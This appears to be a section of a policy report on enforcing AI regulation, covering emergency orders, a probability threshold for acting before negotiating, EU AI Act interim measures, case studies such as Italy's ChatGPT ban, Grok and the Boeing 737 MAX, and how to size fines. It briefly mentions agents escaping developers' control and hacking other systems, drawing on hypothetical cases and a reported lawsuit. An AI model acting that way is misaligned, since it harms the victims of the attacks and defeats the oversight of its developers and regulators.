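One warning sign is a firm that reopens questions it has already settled. A developer might accept in March that its promise covers business customers, then send a new lawyer in April who disputes it. Another is an offer that gets vaguer as the deadline approaches. For example, a firm might first promise to switch off a function by Friday, then propose to "explore options for enhanced controls".

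Some firms will fix only what outsiders can see. If a developer adds monitoring to its public chatbot after a newspaper story but leaves the same gap in its internal systems, it is protecting its reputation. A firm that demands immunity before handing over the basic facts is also showing a bad sign, because the regulator can't know what it would be forgiving.

A regulator that keeps learning about new incidents from journalists has a serious problem. On 9 November, more than three months after the two firms' first briefings, Virkkunen was still saying that the Commission lacked an overall picture, and its latest questions included how many incidents there had been. The firms may not have known either, but a regulator in this position should stop relying on conversation and set binding deadlines for firms to supply the facts.

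Officials can cause the failure too, because after three months of talks they may be reluctant to admit that the time was wasted and so allow a fourth month. The regulator can guard against this by giving the decision to somebody who hasn't attended the meetings. On the date in the opening letter, that person checks the evidence against the list and either closes the matter or starts the formal case. To extend the talks, they should have to write down what the firm has done since the last deadline to justify more time.

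## When to act without negotiating first

Negotiation suits most breaches, but a regulator should act without it when serious or irreversible harm may occur during talks, or when the firm's conduct shows that talks are unlikely to achieve anything. These two situations call for different measures, and a regulator that confuses them may shut down a product over a paperwork offence.

Urgency justifies a temporary order that removes the danger, even if the firm is honest and blameless. If a developer reports at 9 a.m. that one of its agents is attacking a hospital's network, but hesitates to switch it off because paying customers use it, the regulator should order the agent offline by noon. The two sides can then spend a month discussing the cause on friendly terms.

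Futility justifies opening a formal case immediately, with all the usual rights of defence. It doesn't justify an emergency order unless something dangerous is still going on. Three kinds of conduct suggest that talks are futile:

- Concealment. A regulator can't negotiate a sensible remedy with a firm that lies about the facts.
- Deliberate breach. This doesn't cover a firm that openly follows a disputed reading of a rule, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.
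- Broken commitments. A firm that ignored its last promise will probably ignore the next one, unless it tried to keep the promise and lacked the competence.

Concealment can also create urgency, because the regulator no longer knows how large the danger is.

### A rule for urgent cases

A regulator facing a possible emergency has to weigh the harm that talks would allow against the cost of a mistaken order. Let p be the probability that the breach is real, H the harm that an order would avoid each week, d the number of weeks that talks would take, and C the cost of an order that turns out to be a mistake. Acting first avoids harm of H × d if the breach is real and wastes C if it isn't. The regulator should therefore act first when:

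p × H × d > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as:

p > C / (C + H × d)

Suppose a mistaken order would cost €100 million and a real breach does €50 million of harm a week. If talks would take six weeks, a real breach would do €300 million of harm in that time, so officials should act first if they think the probability of a breach is above 100 / (100 + 300), or 25%. If talks would take one week, the threshold is 100 / (100 + 50), or 67%. Officials who are 40% sure of the breach should therefore act first if talks would take six weeks, but negotiate first if they would take one.

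C includes losses to both the firm and its customers. It should also include the loss of a firm's cooperation if the regulator mistakenly shuts it down after it honestly reported a fault.

The threshold depends heavily on how the regulator designs the order and on what the firm does in the meantime.

| Situation | Threshold for acting first |
|---|---|
| Starting case: C = 100, H = 50, d = 6 | 25% |
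| The order switches off one function instead of the whole model, so C = 20 | 6% |
| The order would prevent only half the harm, so H = 25 | 40% |
| The firm agrees to switch off the function itself after a week, so d = 1 | 67% |
| A mistaken order costs 25 a week, and a hearing reverses it after one week instead of four, so C = 25 | 8% |

The last row matters most for designing enforcement powers. A quick hearing protects the firm, and it also lets the regulator act on weaker evidence because mistakes do less harm.

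Instead of issuing an order immediately or negotiating for six weeks, regulators can often ask one precise question and wait briefly for the answer. In the starting case, if officials are 30% sure of the breach, under the rule they should act. An order would have a 70% chance of wasting €100 million, an expected cost of €70 million. Waiting two days for an answer would add only about €4 million in expected harm, so they should ask first if the answer would settle the matter. If the harm were €1 billion a week, the same wait would add about €86 million in expected harm, so they should issue the order and ask afterwards.

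### Where the rule misleads

The rule gives little guidance when nobody knows H, which is most of the time for frontier AI. If experts' estimates of H range from €5 million to €500 million a week, the threshold in the starting case ranges from 77% to 3%, and officials could justify almost any decision by choosing which expert to rely on.

It is better for officials to work backwards, by calculating how much harm would justify acting first and then asking experts whether the harm is that large. For example, if officials think there is a 50% chance of a breach and expect six weeks of talks, acting first is worthwhile if the harm exceeds about €17 million a week. People who disagree widely about the size of a danger may still agree that it is above that figure.

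A second problem is that the rule can justify any order if the imagined disaster is large enough. If someone claims that a model has a 1% chance each week of causing €100 billion of damage, the threshold falls below 2%, and the regulator could ban the model on a rumour. Regulators should therefore use the rule only when they have evidence of a specific route to harm, such as a failed safeguard or an attack already under way, and not on the basis of an expert's general unease.

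The rule uses average harm, so it also doesn't distinguish reversible losses from irreversible ones. Six weeks of harm averaging €50 million a week could be a steady stream of fraud that the firm can repay, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of a €300 billion catastrophe that it can't. A regulator can reasonably act on a lower probability in the second case, as long as the route to catastrophe is credible.

The rule also assumes that the danger comes from the breach. Even when a developer has certainly failed to publish its training-data summary, the failure causes almost no harm per week, so the threshold is close to 100% and the regulator rarely has reason to act before negotiating. If a model is dangerous even though its developer has followed every rule, the regulator may have good reason to want it offline but no legal basis for an order that depends on a breach.

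Finally, the regulator often gets its numbers from the firm, which has an interest in making H look small and C look large. Officials should at least ask customers what an interruption would cost them and ask outside testers what the model can do.

### Interim measures under EU law

The EU's main tool for urgent cases is Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which lets the European Commission order interim measures, up to keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of infringement. The urgency must come from a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must order the measures by formal decision, and must do so before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine.

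The damage has to be serious, but it doesn't have to be irreparable, as it does in EU competition law. But the need for a prima facie finding may stop the Commission from acting when the decision rule would favour acting. If officials see a 10% chance of a breach that could do enormous damage, they probably can't make that finding, but they can ask the provider to pause voluntarily while they test the model.

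The rule on timing is odd because it gives officials this power only before they open proceedings, when they usually know less than they do afterwards. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, Uuk (2026) called the restriction arbitrary in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* and asked for the text to confirm that the power covers models already on sale. The final version keeps the restriction and doesn't include that confirmation. It also doesn't explain whether an interim measure continues once proceedings begin, so the Commission should address this in the order itself.

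Another gap is that Article 101 of the AI Act doesn't list breaking interim measures among its grounds for a fine. In competition cases, the Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaking an interim order and add daily payments. Under the AI Act, it could still fine the provider for the underlying breach, but it would first have to prove that breach.

#### Does the AI Act allow these measures?

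CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, argued in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance rules allow interim measures only against AI systems, not models. An implementing regulation can't create powers that the law it implements doesn't contain, so CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation. It added that interim measures could disrupt many products built on a model and might be technically unworkable for open-source models, since a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

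The text of the regulation gives this argument some support. It cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act as its basis. Its stated subject is arrangements for evaluating models and for proceedings that may end in a fine, neither of which covers taking a model off the market. The introductory paragraphs justify most of the regulation's other rules but don't mention interim measures.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act already allows the European Commission to request a model's withdrawal, so a temporary restriction is arguably a milder form of a power it has. The EU's Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning in 1980, in a case brought by the retailer Camera Care. It held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, even though the legislation of the time didn't mention them, because the Commission might otherwise use its power to end infringements too late to be effective.

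CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, describes the power without raising this objection. CCIA Europe's members have an obvious interest in a narrow reading, but the objection is serious enough that a provider would almost certainly raise it in court.

The Commission can reduce the risk by relying on Article 93 whenever possible. That article is part of the Act itself, requires no prior talks and carries a fine for refusal. An order that cited both provisions and met the conditions of each might survive even if a court struck down Article 5(3).

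### What replaces the talks

A firm that gets no chance to talk before an order needs other protection against mistakes. Article 5(3) sets no expiry date and mentions neither a hearing nor a review. CCIA Europe objected to this too, and asked for the procedural rights in the market surveillance rules as a fallback.

Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*, already gives model providers those rights. It applies Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) to them, with any necessary adjustments. Under Article 18, the authority must give the exact grounds for an order, send it without delay and tell the firm how to challenge it. It must normally give the firm at least ten working days to respond before issuing the order. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority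 must hear the firm as soon as possible afterwards and review the order promptly.

These rules leave a lot to the regulator's judgement, since "promptly" could mean a week or three months. Take a coding model whose refusals customers have learned to bypass, so that they can use it to break into servers. A good emergency order might contain:

- the reasons: the test results, the duty the firm appears to have breached, and why ten working days is too long to wait;
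- the scope: the firm disables the model's ability to run commands on other computers, and everything else stays on;
- the expiry: the order ends after 14 days unless the regulator renews it in writing;
- the hearing: the firm presents its case on day five to an official who did not draft the order;
- the way out: the order ends early if independent testers spend three days trying to bypass a new safeguard and fail.

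Keeping an order narrow does the most to limit the damage from a mistake. This isn't always possible, because the regulator may not know which function is dangerous or the firm may be unable to separate it from the rest. In that case, the regulator can start with a broad order and narrow it at the hearing.

An expiry date on interim measures matters more for AI models than for most products. Frontier models have such short lives that an open-ended measure can amount to a permanent ban that nobody has had to justify properly. EU data protection law limits urgent national measures to three months, which would be a sensible maximum here too. A firm could stall until the order expires, so the regulator should be able to renew it when the firm holds all the missing evidence.

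Court review is necessary but slow, as the European Commission's latest use of interim measures under competition law shows. In October 2025, Meta banned rival AI assistants from the system that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. The Commission opened proceedings on 4 December and sent Meta its written objections on 9 February 2026 (Hausfeld, *Reaching tipping point*). It sent further objections in April, after Meta readmitted its rivals for a fee. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

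The order came almost 27 weeks after the case opened, which is quick for a competition case but far too slow when people are using a model to attack hospitals. Much of that time went on hearing Meta's side before the decision. In an emergency, an AI regulator would have to issue its order first and hear the developer's side afterwards.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend an EU order, so a firm that wants an immediate suspension has to ask the court for one separately. Such a request can succeed, as it did for IMS Health, a company that sold data on drug sales. The Commission ordered it in 2001 to license its system to competitors, and a court suspended the order within months.

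The Commission rarely uses the power, which Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) calls one of its most powerful but historically underused tools. The Meta order was only the second under the current competition rules, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 (the Commission's announcement gives 2009). It lasts until the final decision. Ribera (2026), the commissioner responsible for competition, hoped to reach that decision "before the end of this three-year period", by which time a frontier model would be long obsolete.

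California's SB 53 has no equivalent. The state's Attorney General would have to persuade a court to issue an injunction under another law. This process provides strong independent review, but its speed depends on how quickly a judge can understand the evidence.

### Italy and ChatGPT

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took the best-known emergency action against an AI company. On 20 March, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* recounts. Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It acted partly because of the leak, but also because it thought OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about this and did nothing to keep young children off the service.

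OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the Garante, the Italian data protection authority. On 11 April, the Garante listed the changes it wanted by the end of the month, and the service returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published more information about its use of data, given Europeans a form for objecting to training and asked Italian users to confirm their age. Data protection authorities elsewhere in Europe also set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. The order achieved within a month what might have taken years through ordinary proceedings.

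Critics, including Matteo Salvini, then deputy prime minister, called Italy's ban disproportionate. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around online blocks. The recovery suggests that the ban did little economic damage, but also that it may have protected fewer people than it appeared to.

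The urgency was debatable too. OpenAI had fixed the fault before the order, so stopping the service couldn't undo the leak. The Garante had a stronger case for acting quickly to protect children, and an order requiring only age checks would have been easier to defend than one that stopped the whole service.

The Garante's later penalty was a €15 million fine, announced in December 2024, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that a court suspended the decision in March 2025. The same court annulled it on 18 March 2026, almost three years after the emergency order.

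The Court of Rome annulled the order fining OpenAI because Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, lacked jurisdiction, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. In February 2024, Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base. European data protection law then required pending cases to move to Ireland, even if they concerned earlier conduct. The Garante kept part of its case and issued the fine nine months later.

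The emergency order could still have been lawful, because OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU in March 2023 and any national authority could act. The law also lets national authorities take urgent provisional measures when another country's regulator is in charge, but the court found that this exception didn't apply to the fine. A regulator that acts on emergency grounds still has to check its authority again before it punishes anyone. The AI Office is less likely to face this problem, because the Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on models.

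ADVANT Nctm also notes that one of the Garante's charges was that OpenAI had failed to run a public information campaign the regulator had ordered. Once ChatGPT was back online, the Garante had lost most of its leverage over the remaining promises. Requiring the campaign before lifting the ban, or lifting the ban in stages, would have been safer.

### DeepSeek

The Garante's action against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 rested more on the futility of negotiating. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called the reply completely unsatisfactory, ordered them to stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation.

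Eighteen more days of questions would probably have achieved little, since a firm that rejects the regulator's authority has no reason to negotiate over the details. Enforcement was the weak point. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but the press reported at the time that the website still worked. To enforce an order against a company with no local office or assets, a regulator needs help from others, such as app stores or internet providers.

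South Korea's privacy regulator made more progress through talks. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and agreed to suspend new downloads from 15 February, while existing users kept their access. Downloads resumed in late April after DeepSeek made changes. Talks may therefore work for one regulator even when they are futile for another. The Korean measure was also narrower than the Italian one.

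### Grok

In January 2026, users of X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women so that they appeared undressed. Grok posted the results on X, where anyone with an account could see them. Some of the pictures appeared to show children. Regulators had little doubt that something unlawful was happening, and there were new victims every day, whose pictures nobody could fully remove from circulation.

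Their responses varied a lot in speed:

- On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok.
- On 10 January, Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and Malaysia followed the next day.
- On 12 January, the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X.
- On 16 January, California's Attorney General sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop.
- On 26 January, the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms.

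Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* cites the last of these as an example of the Commission using other laws to examine generative AI. The AI Office's own powers over models were still months from taking effect. The Californian letter and a later one, in which a group of states told OpenAI to stop certain tests, were both demands rather than court orders.

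X changed the product before any of the formal investigations finished. On 9 January it limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, which the British government called insulting to victims. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within weeks, after the company gave assurances. It is hard to tell how much the blocks contributed, because X was also under pressure from politicians, campaigners and the press. Reuters journalists who tested Grok after the changes could still get it to produce some sexualised images.

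Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. That criticism has some force against blocking a whole chatbot, which also cuts off people who use it to check their homework, but very little against disabling one editing function. Suppose mistakenly disabling that function for two weeks would cost €5 million, while the abuse, if real, does €50 million of harm a week. If talks would take two weeks, the regulator should act first even when the probability that the abuse is real is as low as 5%. The evidence on X put that probability far higher.

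Indonesia and Malaysia blocked all of Grok partly because a government can order internet providers to block a service more easily than it can alter the service's code. The Commission was in a better position to demand a narrow change. The Digital Services Act allows interim measures, which the Commission mentioned but did not order when it opened its investigation. Its early order to keep documents was useful and placed almost no burden on X, but it did not help the people in the pictures.

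### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX case shows what can happen when a regulator waits. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Investigators soon focused on MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix.

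Nineteen weeks after the first crash, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the EU's aviation regulator followed on 12 March. That day the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the plane. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and satellite data that linked the two flights. US airlines could not carry passengers on the MAX again for more than 20 months, while Boeing redesigned the software and the FAA required new pilot training.

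The FAA said in its defence that it acted on data rather than public alarm. Waiting for data delayed its response to the second crash by only two or three days, but its decision after the first crash was more important.

In an internal analysis from December 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The analysis became public a year later at a hearing of the US House transportation committee, whose chairman accused the agency of gambling with passengers' lives.

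The figure is less damning than it looks, because it covered roughly 45 years and 4,800 aircraft, and fewer than 400 were flying by March 2019. If the risk rose in line with the number of aircraft, the analysis implied only about a 1% chance of another crash in those 19 weeks. On that estimate, waiting for the fix would have led to one or two deaths on average, while grounding the fleet would have cost airlines and Boeing billions of dollars. An official who trusted the estimate could have decided in good faith to wait.

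The FAA's estimate of H was probably far too low, though the agency may instead have been extremely unlucky. The FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within seconds to a confusing burst of alarms, but nobody had properly tested this safeguard under realistic conditions. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the system as instructed, but could not regain control and appear to have switched it back on.

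Boeing had also withheld information. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. The FAA had therefore based its early judgements about pilot training partly on misleading information from Boeing.

The FAA could have required every MAX pilot to practise the emergency in a simulator by a fixed date, and grounded the aircraft of any airline that missed it. That might have exposed the problem at a fraction of the cost of grounding the whole fleet. An AI regulator could easily repeat the FAA's mistake by accepting a developer's assurance that staff will notice if an agent misbehaves. It should have somebody test whether they do before it lets the model keep running on that basis.

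## Choosing and sizing formal measures

An emergency order controls a danger for a few weeks at most. If the firm still hasn't fixed the problem, or if talks have failed, the regulator has to choose a lasting measure. The choice should depend mainly on why the firm broke the rule.

### Matching the measure to the cause

Most breaches happen because the firm misunderstood the rule (ignorance), couldn't meet it (incapacity), expected to gain by breaking it (calculation) or rejected the regulator's authority (defiance).

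| Measure | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective order | Ignorance | Useless if the firm can't comply |
| Restriction or recall | Incapacity; defiance while a danger continues | Hurts customers |
| Independent monitor | Incapacity | Few people are qualified |
| Fine | Calculation | Often comes years after the breach |
| Surrender of profits | Calculation | The gain is hard to measure |
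| Daily penalty | Defiance | The EU has it for AI systems but not for models |
| Publicity | Calculation | Nobody can control its size |
| Liability of named managers | Calculation, defiance | Hard to prove who decided what |

A corrective order is usually enough when a developer has broken an obligation out of ignorance. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission "may request" a provider to comply, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Despite the word "request", a provider that refuses can be fined. A good order specifies the result, the deadline and the proof required, and leaves the method to the developer's engineers. For example, it might give the developer until 1 May to show that an outside team spent two weeks trying to copy the model's weights and failed. An order to "improve access controls" would be too vague, because the developer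 could satisfy it by buying some software.

A firm that breaks its obligations because it lacks the competence to meet them needs outside help. The regulator can restrict the dangerous function until the firm has fixed it, and appoint a monitor, an independent expert who checks the repairs and reports to the regulator. The firm should pay the monitor but have no power to choose or dismiss them.

Boeing's 2021 settlement over the 737 MAX shows the risk of settling without an independent monitor. Boeing paid and agreed to improve its compliance programme, but nobody independent was required to check that it did. In May 2024, US prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run the programme properly. A monitor might not have prevented the failure, but would probably have noticed it sooner.

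The Commission used both kinds of measure against the shopping platform Temu. It fined the company €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*. In October it accepted Temu's plan to remedy some of the violations within four months, with an independent audit. A regulator could sensibly treat an AI developer the same way, using a fine for past violations and an audited plan for future conduct.

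Publicity costs the regulator almost nothing, and the law doesn't cap the losses it can cause. It works on a firm that weighs costs against benefits and whose customers care about the breach, as a bank would if it learned that its supplier had hidden a security failure. But the regulator can't predict whether a developer will lose a tenth of its customers or none. A report that a model broke into other companies' servers might even attract buyers who want the most capable model. Publishing a proven breach is good practice because other firms learn from it, but the effect on the developer is too unpredictable for publicity to be the main penalty.

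### How large the penalties are

A developer might have earned $20 billion last year and now be earning at a rate of $40 billion a year. These figures resemble OpenAI's. Its chief financial officer put annualised revenue above $20 billion for 2025, according to Sherwood News, and The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Neither figure is audited. Annualised revenue also scales up revenue from a short recent period to a full year, so a fast-growing firm's actual turnover for the year is lower.

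| Measure | Cost to the firm | Time to earn it at $40 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 maximum for one violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| New York or Illinois maximum for a repeat violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |
| One-week delay to a product that earns a tenth of revenue | $77 million | 17 hours |
| EU ceiling, 3% of last year's turnover | $600 million | 5½ days |

A firm that has to delay one product for a week loses $77 million in revenue, 77 times California's maximum penalty. Its net loss is smaller, because it saves the cost of running the product and some customers will buy a week later. The loss could also be larger if a rival launches first. Even so, a regulator that can impose only small fines but can delay a launch should rely on the delay.

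The EU ceiling is based on turnover in the "preceding financial year". In competition cases, that normally means the year before the decision. If the courts read the AI Act the same way, a growing firm's ceiling will rise during the Commission's investigation. California's maximum is fixed and applies only to large frontier developers, as O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) notes.

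### What counts as one violation

When a law sets a penalty per violation, how violations are counted can matter more than the amount set for each one. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation, along with better monitoring and secure testing. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, the penalty is $200,000, which the firm in the table would earn in under three minutes.

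But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about its safeguards. If a court counted each misled customer as a violation, the maximum penalty for one million customers would be $2.5 billion, more than four times the EU ceiling.

California courts have accepted large counts of violations. In 2020 a judge found that Johnson & Johnson had marketed pelvic mesh implants deceptively, counted about 275,000 misleading communications and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, a total of $344 million. In 2022 an appeals court cut this to $302 million because the state hadn't proved what sales staff told doctors in conversation. A developer's published safety promises are easier to count because they are written.

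No unit for counting violations is ideal. If regulators count incidents, a developer that searches its logs and finds 80 faces a larger penalty than one that never looks. If they count users, a trivial error in a popular chatbot could bring a larger penalty than a dangerous failure in a specialist tool. Counting days works better for a continuing breach, such as a missing safeguard, because it gives the firm a reason to fix the problem quickly. For a skipped test, the natural unit is each model released without the test. SB 53 doesn't settle whether a month without a safety framework is one violation or 30, so the Attorney General should publish a view before a case depends on the answer.

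### Daily penalties and defiance

A daily penalty suits a firm that can comply but refuses, because the firm can end the penalty at any time by complying. The EU's maximum for AI systems is 5% of average daily income or turnover, or about $2.7 million a day for a firm with annual turnover of $20 billion. At 5% of daily turnover, penalties take 219 days to reach 3% of annual turnover, whatever the firm's size.

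The Commission is still writing the procedure for these cases. A draft published on 12 October 2026 would give companies access to the evidence against them only through outside advisers, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The Commission planned to adopt the draft by the end of the year.

Daily penalties have had mixed results, and the amounts seem to matter. In January 2022, the Dutch competition authority began charging Apple €5 million a week, up to a total of €50 million, for not letting dating apps use other payment systems. Even the full amount was small for Apple, which earned about $1 billion a day. Apple offered changes that the authority rejected, and let the penalty run for ten weeks until it reached the limit. It complied in June, after the authority had started preparing a second penalty.

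Microsoft held out longer against the Commission, which in 2004 had fined it €497 million and ordered it to share technical information with competitors. In 2006 the Commission charged it €280.5 million for 187 days of non-compliance, or €1.5 million a day. This daily charge was under 2% of Microsoft's daily revenue. The company fully complied only in October 2007, a month after losing its main court case.

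The Commission has no daily penalty for models. If a developer refuses to withdraw a model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of turnover, which is $600 million for the firm in the example. A model that brings in half of that firm's current revenue earns $600 million in 11 days, so a defiant developer could pay the fine and keep selling the model. The Commission could presumably make a new request and fine the developer again, but each fine requires full proceedings. Extending daily penalties to models would close this gap.

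### Taking away the gain

California also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices the state is suing over, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Making a firm surrender its profits from a breach works where a fixed maximum fine would be trivial, because the amount rises with the firm's gain. But it isn't enough by itself. If a firm gains $77 million by launching a week early and has a one in four chance of getting caught, it is still about $58 million better off on average. The regulator therefore needs to add a penalty.

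Profits can also be hard to find. A developer that spends more than it earns may have none, and an agent that escapes during internal testing brings in no sales. The gain from a breach is often a lead over rivals, and the most direct way to remove a four-week lead is to delay the firm's next launch by four weeks.

The AI Act gives the Commission no separate power to take profits from models. The Commission would instead have to account for those profits when setting a fine, which Article 101 requires to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

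### The deterrence trap

Raising a fine stops adding deterrence once the fine exceeds what the firm can pay. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, called this the deterrence trap. Suppose a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8% chance of conviction. Becker's formula puts the minimum fine needed to deter the crime at $1 million divided by 0.08, or $12.5 million. The company can't pay the last $2.5 million, so that part of the fine doesn't deter it, and the law can't imprison a company as it could a person.

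Coffee expected the trap to matter most for safety and environmental offences. A firm can hide a safety problem on its own, whereas price-fixing requires several companies, any of which may reveal it. Hidden safety problems are therefore less likely to be detected, so a larger fine is needed to deter them. The same applies when an AI developer skips a safety test.

In its original form, the trap is that a firm can't afford a fine large enough to deter it, which is rarely true of a firm this rich. Deterring a $77 million gain at an 8% chance of detection takes a fine of about $960 million, which the developer in the example earns in nine days. But the EU's ceiling is $600 million, so the law prevents a large enough fine even though the firm could pay it.

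With a $600 million ceiling, a fine can deter a gain of up to $150 million if the chance of detection is 25%, but only $48 million if the chance is 8%. Launching a week early could gain a developer up to $77 million, which the fine could deter at a 25% chance but not at 8%. Launching a month early could gain it up to $333 million, and the Commission would need at least a 56% chance of detecting and proving the breach to deter that. Spending on inspectors and protecting whistleblowers may therefore achieve more than raising the ceiling.

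No developer could pay for an accident that did trillions of dollars of damage. Beyond a certain point, its owners have nothing more to lose from a worse disaster, so fines set afterwards can't deter them enough. The regulator has to prevent the accident with restrictions and tested safeguards, or punish the risky conduct before anything goes wrong.

Severe fines have another drawback, which Coffee calls overspill. Shareholders bear the fine, and the losses may reach workers and customers who did nothing wrong. Judges know this and hesitate to impose such fines. An AI developer might also cut its safety team to pay the fine.

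One possible remedy is an equity fine, in which the company hands over newly issued shares instead of cash. If a developer worth $500 billion issued shares equal to 1% of the company to a fund for victims, the fund would receive about $5 billion. The firm would lose no cash and so would not need to lay anyone off, while executives with large shareholdings would see their shares lose value along with those of other owners. Employees often hold shares in AI companies too, so an equity fine would reduce the harm to people who weren't responsible for the breach but not eliminate it. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 provides for equity fines, though a firm could agree to one in a settlement.

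### Reaching the people who decide

Managers may break the law even when the risk is not worth it for the company. In one of Coffee's examples, a crime carries a 40% risk of detection, which is too high for the company. But a middle manager who obeys the law has a 50% chance of missing a profit target and losing his job. He breaks the law to protect his job, since the conviction would fall on the company.

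Coffee also cites experiments in which businesspeople made riskier decisions in small groups than alone, but later research found that groups tend to become more extreme in whichever direction their members already lean. In a company racing its rivals, that direction is probably towards launching.

His account needs adjusting for frontier AI. He thought most corporate crime happened at lower and middle levels, because the head offices of large, decentralised companies set profit targets and left others to decide how to meet them. The chief executive of a frontier developer usually takes part in decisions about major launches, so responsibility is likely to lie with more senior people. But managers still fear missing a launch date in much the same way as they would fear missing a profit target.

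More than three decades later, Coffee, in *Crime and the Corporation*, described society as choosing between holding executives and holding shareholders responsible for offences they may not have committed. Holding executives responsible for everything their staff do conflicts with American legal tradition, while limited liability caps what shareholders can lose. He looked for alternatives to both.

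Regulators can instead make a named person vouch for specific facts. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 privacy settlement with Facebook required Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company was following its new privacy programme, with personal penalties for a false certificate. British banks must assign each important responsibility to a senior manager, whom regulators can fine for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area.

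Article 101 of the AI Act covers only providers, and SB 53's penalties cover only large developers, so regulators can't fine individuals under either. A settlement or a new law could require an executive to sign a statement before each launch that the company has finished the tests it promised. The signer should have the power to stop the launch. If the head of safety has to sign but the chief executive decides, good people will refuse the head of safety job.

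Regulators should not pursue only individuals, because the company can replace a guilty manager without removing the pressure that led to the offence. Pursuing the company and its managers together can save effort, since the same evidence applies to both cases and managers may testify against the company in exchange for leniency.

### The steps of an EU fine

The Commission can demand corrective measures before it opens a case that could lead to a fine, so it can deal with a continuing danger first. After that, under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation and Article 101, a case runs as follows:

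1. Opening. The Commission opens proceedings over conduct for which Article 101 allows a fine.
2. Preliminary findings. It sends the provider its provisional view of the breach.
3. Access to the file. The provider can ask for the evidence, but only from this point on.
4. Reply. The provider has at least 21 days to answer in writing, in at most 50 pages.
5. Decision. The Commission imposes a fine, or closes the case by a formal decision if it finds no grounds for one.
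6. Court. The provider can appeal to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.
7. Collection. The Commission has five years from the date the decision becomes final to enforce payment.

The draft set the minimum reply time at 14 days, according to PPC Land (2026). The three weeks now allowed is still short for a dispute about how a model behaves. The 50-page limit is less strict than it sounds, because each page can hold 4,700 characters, which allows roughly 40,000 words in total, and proportionate annexes of evidence don't count. The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing, which firms get in competition cases.

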